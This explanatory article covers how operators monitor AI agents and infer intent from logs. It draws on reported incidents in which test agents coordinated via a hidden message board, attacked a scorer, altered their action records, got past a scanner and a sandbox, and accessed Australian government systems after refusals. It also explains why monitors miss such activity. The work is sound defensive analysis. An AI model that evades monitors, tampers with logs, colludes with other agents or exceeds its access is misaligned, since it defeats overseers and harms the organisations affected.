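METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI had the scorer read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. The attack was part of their effort to defeat that check.

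The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote before acting. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more, but the two accounts are compatible because most of the agents had both aims.

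#### What counts could have shown

Neither report tests a sliding-window monitor on the incident, so its likely performance can only be inferred. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about seven an hour each. If they were otherwise making 360 calls an hour, like the support agent, these messages would raise the z-score by only 0.4. Over the whole period, each agent averaged fewer than 60 messages and files.

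The result would also depend on where the monitor counted. The agents split each file into about 190 entries on average, and many used scripts to send them. A script that sent hundreds of requests to the shared service might appear in the agent's own log as one tool call, so counting requests at the service could have revealed a burst that counting tool calls missed.

A clock-time window would have needed better records than METR received. Those records had no times for individual actions, and METR had to reconstruct approximate ones. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so a live monitor might have had access to exact times.

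METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task. Arora's statement that none of the agents looked suspicious individually may therefore be true of their call counts, but it isn't true of their reasoning. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on some of the records, and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are retrospective, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms either system would have raised.

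The actual warnings came from shared infrastructure. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and found an earlier message board, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents made so many requests that the shared service stopped working. In effect, their pooled request count had crossed a limit. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. An alert about unusual account activity on 19 July finally led to the discovery.

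Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act as well as a failure to notice. OpenAI's tools raised alarms about the agents' activity before the attack, so Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, went too far when he told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still caught none of this. Better detection alone might not have prevented the attack, because staff had already decided once to let the agents continue.

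OpenAI also could not have relied on the agents to report each other. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none of them did.

#### Monitoring the connections

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends keeping a baseline for the group as well as for each agent. It suggests tracking how often agents exchange messages, how quickly they respond, how many errors each pair of agents produces, and which agents communicate with each other. Agents that should be isolated normally exchange no messages, so a single message is enough to raise an alarm.

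The difficulty is recognizing the message. AWS's measures rely mainly on the channels agents are supposed to use, but OpenAI's agents left messages in a service for distributing software. A monitor for that service could have counted how many different agents wrote to each location. If agents normally only download packages, even 50 writers at one location would stand out. This count would be less useful for a shared code repository, where many writers are normal.

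Choosing agents by what they have in common also avoids diluting the signal. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for the tests. Suppose there were 20,000, and the 1,200 that used the message board each had a rise of 0.2 standard deviations. Pooling all 20,000 would give a z of 1.7, and pooling only the 1,200 would give 6.9.

A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so monitoring every pair with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% per pair would produce about 500 false alarms a day. It would also require a lot of records, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically store and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and interaction between agents. Even if it could, some of the records would belong to other companies that don't share them. Arora sees the same problem when agents from two companies negotiate or exchange data, because neither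 company has the whole record. A joint monitor would need common identifiers for agents and tasks, and an agreement about who may read the customer data in the logs.

### Misconduct in the baseline from the start

A baseline describes what an agent usually does, which may differ from what it should do. Suppose one in ten of the support agent's order lookups has, since its first day, been for a customer unrelated to the conversation. At two lookups a minute, that is 288 wrong lookups a day. Because the baseline includes them, their average effect on the z-score is zero, whatever the window or threshold. Removing extreme values from the learning data doesn't help, because the misconduct is spread evenly through it. Comparing the agent with other copies doesn't help either if they all have the same fault.

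OpenAI traces the first message-board post in its research environment to 12 May, eight weeks before the agents set up the board they used in the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. A 30-day baseline learned in early July would therefore have included earlier misconduct of the same kind, although neither report says OpenAI used one.

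A later copy of the shared service's storage was even less suitable for learning what was normal. METR estimated that fewer than 5% of the entries other than messages in the area used for the message board looked like legitimate use. Most of the rest appeared to come from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. A monitor trained on these entries could have flagged an ordinary software download as anomalous.

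Even with a clean baseline, a monitor that counted unauthorized messages might have missed how the behaviour changed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, had risen sharply.

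To find misconduct like this, the operator needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own past. Arora argues that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organizations never write one down. For the support agent, the boundary might be that it can look up an order only if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. A program can check this if the log records both the customer and the order's owner. If the rule is harder to express, a person can check a random sample instead. By the 3 / n rule, checking about 30 random lookups gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one if one in ten is wrong. At a minute each, this takes half an hour. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the same confidence requires about 3,000 lookups and 50 hours. Random checks are therefore a quick way to find frequent misconduct, which distorts a baseline most, but a poor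 way to find rare misconduct.

### Actions that are missing from the log or altered

If the support agent makes twelve calls in a minute but only six reach the log, the z-score is zero. Missing entries make an agent look less active, and many monitors raise an alarm only when activity rises.

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident and found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, in which the recorded command or its result didn't match what had happened. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests. It found no agent that had changed earlier entries, but it couldn't rule this out, since successful tampering might leave no trace.

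According to The Indian Express, Arora said that roughly one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records to hide what they had done. This is a stronger claim than METR's, whose 20% figure counts agents that expressed interest in tampering, whether or not they attempted it. The agents' reasoning also suggested that the tampering was meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Arora's broader concern is still justified, because a monitor is unreliable if it uses records that the agent can edit.

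The two investigations differ on whether this happened. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record from the one METR received, but the reports don't make this clear. An operator should find out which record the monitor reads and whether the agent, or anything the agent can control, can change it.

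Records can also disappear by accident. METR estimated that its transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased recent entries.

#### Comparing two records

An operator can detect missing entries by comparing two records from independent sources. METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The support agent's operator could run the same kind of check continuously by comparing the agent's log with records from the order system, the help search and the email service.

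Comparing the two records is far more sensitive than counting calls. One missing call lowers a one-minute count by only 0.4 standard deviations, but it appears in the comparison as an unmatched entry. The comparison can also reveal an altered entry if both records contain the arguments and the result.

This check requires every tool to keep its own record and use the same identifier for each call. Ordinary faults will also cause mismatches. If 0.1% of entries are late or lost for harmless reasons, the support agent's 8,640 daily calls will produce about nine mismatches a day, and 1,000 such agents will produce more than 8,000. The operator can wait for late entries before raising an alarm, then look for agents with unusually many mismatches or for any mismatch involving a sensitive tool.

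Cragg recommends recording every action at the system level, in a store that the agent can't alter. This protects the record only as long as the store is secure. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the service that held their message board, so METR couldn't rule out that the agents had changed or deleted messages.

Reconstructing events afterwards is expensive even when the records survive. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days, roughly $300 per transcript. AI models did much of the reading, and the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice the models' mistakes. OpenAI is now reviewing 50 petabytes of data for other incidents involving its agents, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day.

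## Judging intent from logged activity

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why an agent acted as it did. Suppose the support agent looks up 40 orders in ten minutes, each for a different customer, and sends no replies. A monitor that tracks the sequence of calls raises an alarm after the first few lookups, but three explanations fit the log equally well. A supervisor may have asked the agent to audit late deliveries. A supervisor may have asked about one customer's open orders, and the agent thought the request covered every customer. Or someone may have hidden an instruction in a message to make the agent copy customer records.

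### Why the log leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H once the investigator has evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the explanation before considering the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose that out of 10,000 agent-hours, 9,990 contain only ordinary work, seven contain an assigned audit, two contain a misread instruction and one contains a theft. An hour with an audit, a misread instruction or a theft has a 90% chance of producing a run of lookups like this. An hour of ordinary work has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

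| Explanation | Probability before the log | Chance of such a log | Probability after the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 99.90% | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| Assigned audit | 0.07% | 90% | 69% |
| Misread instruction | 0.02% | 90% | 20% |
| Data theft | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |

The log almost rules out ordinary work, so the alarm did its job. But an audit is still seven times as likely as a theft, exactly as it was before. For any two explanations,

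odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

and when both explanations predict the log equally well, the last fraction is 1. A log of 400 lookups wouldn't help either, if a large audit would look the same. Two investigators who disagree about how common audits are will still disagree after reading every entry.

Evidence changes the odds between explanations only if it is more likely under some of them than others. Suppose that 95% of assigned audits leave an entry in the company's work system, while misread instructions and thefts never do, and that the lookup results go to an outside address in 1% of audits, 2% of misread instructions and 60% of thefts. The table leaves out the small remaining chance that the activity was ordinary work.

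| Evidence | Audit | Misread instruction | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| No audit in the work system | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| No audit, and results went to an outside address | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| No audit, and results stayed inside the company | 13% | 72% | 15% |

These percentages are invented, and a real investigator will rarely have good ones. The calculation still helps in deciding where to look next, because a check is worth making only if its result would differ between the explanations. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, but a dishonest employee could defeat both checks by filing a false audit request and keeping the copied records on a company computer for a week.

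### Four separate questions

An alarm can show at most that the behaviour was unusual. Whether it was permitted, whether it did harm and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, and the answers often differ.

| Case | Unusual? | Permitted? | Harmful? | Meant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies double on the morning of a product recall | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, customers asked for help |
| The agent sends one customer another's address | No | No | Yes | Unclear from the log |
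| The agent requests a refund three times | Yes | No | No, the system refused each request | The refund, yes; breaking a rule, unclear |
| The agent deletes 20 accounts from a manager's faulty list | No | Yes | Yes | The deletions, yes; the loss, no |

Each question needs different evidence. The answer to the first comes from the baseline, and the answer to the second from a written rule. The third depends on effects outside the log, such as who received the address. The last is the hardest to answer, partly because someone can intend an action without intending its consequences or knowing that it breaks a rule.

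Judging intent also requires specifying whose intent is meant. Snowflake, a company that sells data software, divides dangerous agent activity into overreach, in which the agent exceeds a legitimate objective, and misuse, in which a user steers it towards a harmful one. In the theft explanation, the goal belongs to the thief, and the agent may have treated the hidden instruction as part of its job. The developer's intent is separate from both. When OpenAI apologized for its agents' access to Australian government websites, it said that it "did not intend for this activity to occur" (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). That statement describes what the company intended but doesn't establish what goal the agents' actions served.

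Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a model took action on real systems while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute's researchers said they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. They also said that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. An agent that breaks into a real company's systems believing they are a practice target could run the same commands as one that knows they are real.

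### A forbidden result from acceptable steps

The evidence of intent was unusually good in one case involving OpenAI's long-running model, which the company later tested by rerunning old tasks. OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own, although nobody would have approved the result.

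A reviewer who saw only the separate actions would have had to guess why the model took them. According to OpenAI, the model wrote explicitly, both in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, that the steps were meant to get round the scanner. This is about as strong as logged evidence of the immediate purpose can be. The comments also suggest that the model wasn't trying to deceive its user, since a deceptive model would be unlikely to explain its plan to them. Its wider goal appears to have been to solve the assigned problem.

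A second incident with the same model is harder to interpret. OpenAI was running the model on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model tried to follow the benchmark's instructions. The sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model off outside systems, blocked it at first, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results.

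A conflict between two instructions can explain why the model tried to publish on GitHub. It doesn't as easily explain why the model spent an hour trying to get past the sandbox, since the barrier was itself a sign that publishing was not allowed. But the model may have treated the barrier as a technical fault. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task, so persistence alone could account for much of the difference. OpenAI reports no statement of purpose for this incident, so more than one explanation remains possible.

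The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within limits for longer. Forgetting the instruction is therefore another possible explanation when an agent breaches a limit late in a long task. It is a poor explanation if the trajectory shows that the agent mentioned the limit shortly before crossing it.

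### The Medicare case

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal had an ordinary assignment. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model in June 2026 on research questions it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

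Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and gained access to non-public data there. According to OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. The company found no sign that the agent had opened any patient's records.

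Two of the four questions have fairly clear answers. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was not permitted. The known harm was limited, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, but stolen credentials can cause harm later. Whether the activity was unusual depends on where it was observed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia's systems did not detect it and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

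#### Refusal followed by another attempt

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Marles said that it chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Both ministers described the sequence of events accurately, but their words suggest defiance, which the sequence alone can't establish.

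A refusal in the results an agent received shows that the agent met a limit, but not that it treated the limit as a prohibition. Websites refuse requests because a page has moved, a login has expired, a server is overloaded or the visitor looks like a robot. Looking for another source is a common and often correct response.

Suppose that 10% of agents would use any route that works, and the other 90% would never go beyond public sources. After a refusal, all of the first kind try another route, and so do 70% of the second kind. The probability that an agent which tries again is of the first kind is then

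0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 14%

This is hardly more than the original 10%. Chetan Arora rightly advises treating the pattern as a red flag that calls for a closer look, but it is weak evidence about purpose.

An investigator can learn far more from the agent's choice of second route. An agent that keeps to public sources would have tried another public page, but the Medicare agent ran commands on a government server. The investigator can conclude that it would go beyond public sources to answer a question, but not that it recognized this as forbidden or wanted the files for anything except the answer. The exact text of its assignment would help, because the developers may have left out a limit they took for granted. Its reasoning between the refusal and the next attempt would also help.

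The agents downloaded statistics from the Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing services, and the material appears to have been public all along. They also made separate, unsuccessful attempts to bypass the institute's access controls. A rule that flagged every new attempt after a refusal would flag the downloads and the bypass attempts alike.

#### When nobody can say what was permitted

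OpenAI's review found activity at two more Australian organizations, and in both cases it is hard to tell even whether the access was permitted. Agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system at Victoria's health department and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's own access policies. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The bureau's system returned configuration details, operational logs and information about the website, but the model did not access individuals' crime records.

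When the government first disclosed the Medicare incident, Marles said that the agents' interactions with the other three websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. In a statement four days later, OpenAI mentioned the exposed key and the failed attempts to bypass controls, which complicate his assessment. Marles may have had good reason for his view at the time, but visits that look normal in a website's log can look different when compared with the agent's own record.

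### What the assignment and the permissions add

An agent's assignment and permissions are usually the easiest evidence to collect, and they can change how an investigator interprets a whole log. Help Net Security, reporting on the Abnormal AI survey, notes that a log records that an agent opened a file, while the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a reason to open it. The investigator also needs to know whose permissions the agent was using.

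Snowflake's product, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, uses a small, inexpensive model to screen each trajectory. A more capable model then examines the suspicious ones with extra context, including people's roles and the authorized scope of their work. Snowflake reports that it ran the system for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job was to attack the company's systems as a test. The system initially found risky activity by every one of these employees, but it raised no alerts once it took account of what they had permission to test.

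This is evidence that context helps, but it shows little about how well the system judges that context. A system that automatically cleared anyone with the right job title would have produced the same result. A stronger test would include a few testers who went beyond their authorized scope, and Snowflake doesn't mention any.

In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had stopped a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled mapping a network, a common first step in an attack. Three other models reviewed every trajectory, including those the system had cleared, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases, but it would not find any that all three models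 got wrong.

Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which could still mean up to 36 a day. If each took four hours, as an anomaly does for many security teams, 36 would occupy 18 people full time.

Google's system has three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning detectors first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer reasons about those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls and their arguments. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't stop an action before it happens. The system needs logs of the agent's prompts and responses, which are optional in OpenTelemetry.

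Google says the system detects "suspicious intent", but its threat categories mostly describe behaviour. For example, a rogue agent is one that abandons its declared role, bypasses safety guardrails or departs from its instructions. An agent could do any of these through a misunderstanding. The category for excessive use of computing power covers both intentional and runaway consumption. A verdict from this system is therefore best read as a finding that the agent left its assigned role, along with a proposed explanation. Google gives no accuracy figures, so an operator would have to measure how often those explanations are right.

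Both designs can miss bad sessions because the later stages receive only what the first stage passes on. If the first stage catches 90% of bad sessions and the second correctly judges 90% of those, the system finds 81%. The loss is greatest for behaviour that looks wrong only in context. In one of Snowflake's examples, an agent resolving a support request retrieves restricted financial data and sends it to someone who isn't authorized to have it. This closely resembles the support agent's address error. If the first stage lacks information about who may receive the data, the session may never reach the stage that has it.

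### What the reasoning adds

An agent's chain of thought is the most direct evidence of its intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that frontier reasoning models often state their plans clearly there. Some wrote "Let's hack" when they were about to subvert a coding task. A second language model could read this reasoning and flag misbehaviour, such as tampering with the tests that check a program. METR relied on the same kind of evidence to find out why agents attacked Hugging Face.

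However, OpenAI found that penalizing a model for such thoughts during training made it hide its intent, while most of the misbehaviour continued. The company therefore recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

Hiding has very different effects on what an investigator can infer from finding a stated plan and from finding none. Suppose the investigator thinks an agent is equally likely to have got round a control deliberately or by mistake. Suppose also that 0.5% of agents acting by mistake write something that reads like a plan to break the rules, perhaps because programmers also call a clumsy repair a "hack". The table compares a model that states its plan in 80% of deliberate cases with one that states it in 20%.

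| Finding in the reasoning | States its plan in 80% of cases | States its plan in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A stated plan | 99% likely to be deliberate | 98% likely to be deliberate |
| No stated plan | 17% likely to be deliberate | 45% likely to be deliberate |

A stated plan is strong evidence for both models. Finding no stated plan is fairly reassuring for the first model but nearly worthless for the second, where it lowers the probability only from 50% to 45%. An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained should therefore give little weight to innocent-looking reasoning.

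A monitor also needs to check an agent's stated plan against the actions that followed. An agent may consider a forbidden step and reject it, or write that it will look only at public data and then do something else. A hijacked agent may sincerely describe its goal even though an attacker supplied it.

#### OpenAI's layered investigation

OpenAI now combines several kinds of evidence before it alerts a person. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that begins with activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the company tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms, and also sends the second model a random 5% of the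 activity the probes don't flag. This sample reduces the weakness of staged systems by letting OpenAI estimate what the first stage misses. Some sensitive work, including the most advanced training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the second model.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent checks the purpose of the task, reads the available transcripts and reconstructs the order of events. For some sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert someone. This helps to judge the agent's purpose and to check the accuracy of the record, since a transcript may omit network activity.

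OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and for alignment. Security investigators look for events that need a response, such as unauthorized access, and alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. This division is sensible because nobody needs to know why an agent left its sandbox before stopping it. In September 2026, the monitors detected a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The July attack began in evaluations where these monitors were not running.

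#### Evidence from tests

Tests of a model can help estimate the starting probabilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether its agents bypass explicit refusals or conceal obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. If a model almost never bypasses a refusal in these tests, an innocent explanation of a suspicious log becomes more plausible.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is checking. For such models, the test results would overstate the chance of misconduct. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the results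 are useful for comparing models even when the rates differ between the test and real use.

Rerunning a suspicious task has the same problem, and is also subject to the randomness that affected OpenAI's replay test. If the second run is harmless, the agent may have recognized the copy or chosen differently by chance. Running the task many times and changing one thing, such as the wording of the assignment, is more informative. If the support agent looks up everyone's orders in 18 of 20 runs with the original request and in none of 20 with a clearer one, a misread instruction becomes by far the best explanation.

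### Investigating an alarm

The following procedure leaves the question of intent until the investigator has the evidence to address it.

1. Limit any continuing harm. Pause the tools that can make changes, and copy the logs and the agent's instructions to a place the agent can't edit. This step requires no view about why the agent acted.
2. Establish what happened and which agent did it, using two independent records if possible. Short-lived agents make this difficult. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team may have the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. The first report of an incident also needs confirmation. Services Australia took five days after OpenAI's email to confirm that the weakness in its portal existed, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking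 them.
3. Collect every instruction the agent received, including its standing instructions, the user's request and any text in documents or tool results. Look for conflicts, like the one between Slack and GitHub, and for instructions that may have come from an attacker.
4. Compare the actions with the written permissions in force at the time. If no rule covered the case, record that. A rule written after the incident can't settle whether the action was permitted when it happened.
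5. Trace the effects outside the log. Find out who received data, what changed and whether anyone can reverse it. Include attempts that failed, because they may have been dangerous even if they did no harm.
6. Write down the possible explanations before reading the agent's reasoning, including a faulty tool and a faulty monitor. For each, note what other evidence should exist if it is true, then look first for evidence that would separate the most likely ones.
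7. Read the trajectory and the reasoning around the point where the agent changed course, such as the moment after a refusal. Check whether it mentioned the limit, how it interpreted the refusal and whether its later actions matched its plan.
8. State separately whether the behaviour was unusual, permitted, harmful and meant. If more than one explanation is still plausible, report them all and name the evidence that would decide between them.

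The wording of the conclusion deserves as much care as the search. Verbs such as "stole", "hid" and "attacked" imply intent, and readers will remember them after forgetting the qualifications.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lookups for 40 customers | The agent looked up 40 customers' orders in ten minutes | The agent harvested customer data |
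| A refusal, then another attempt | After a refusal, the agent tried another route | The agent knew it was breaking the rules |
| Reasoning that states a plan to avoid a check | The agent's reasoning gave avoiding the check as the purpose | The agent wanted to deceive the company |
| Innocent-looking reasoning | The reasoning contains no stated plan to break a rule | The agent acted in good faith |
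| No trace of copied records | The email and network logs for that day contain no sign of copied records | No records left the company |

The last row matters because findings change. Information Age reports that OpenAI told Services Australia in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. By 28 September, the company was listing credentials among what its model had retrieved. The first statement may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but anyone who took it to mean that the model hadn't accessed credentials would have been wrong. A conclusion should therefore include its date and the records the investigator searched.

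For the 40 lookups, suppose the investigator finds no audit request and no sign that the results left the company. The agent's reasoning mentions "checking all open orders", and the supervisor's message was ambiguous. A fair conclusion might be:

> The support agent looked up 40 customers' orders in ten minutes, which was unusual for it. Its written rules allow lookups only for the customer in the conversation, and we found no assignment that made an exception. The email and network logs for that day contain no sign that the records left the company. The agent most likely misread a supervisor's request. We have not excluded a hidden instruction, because two of the messages it read that morning are missing from the log.
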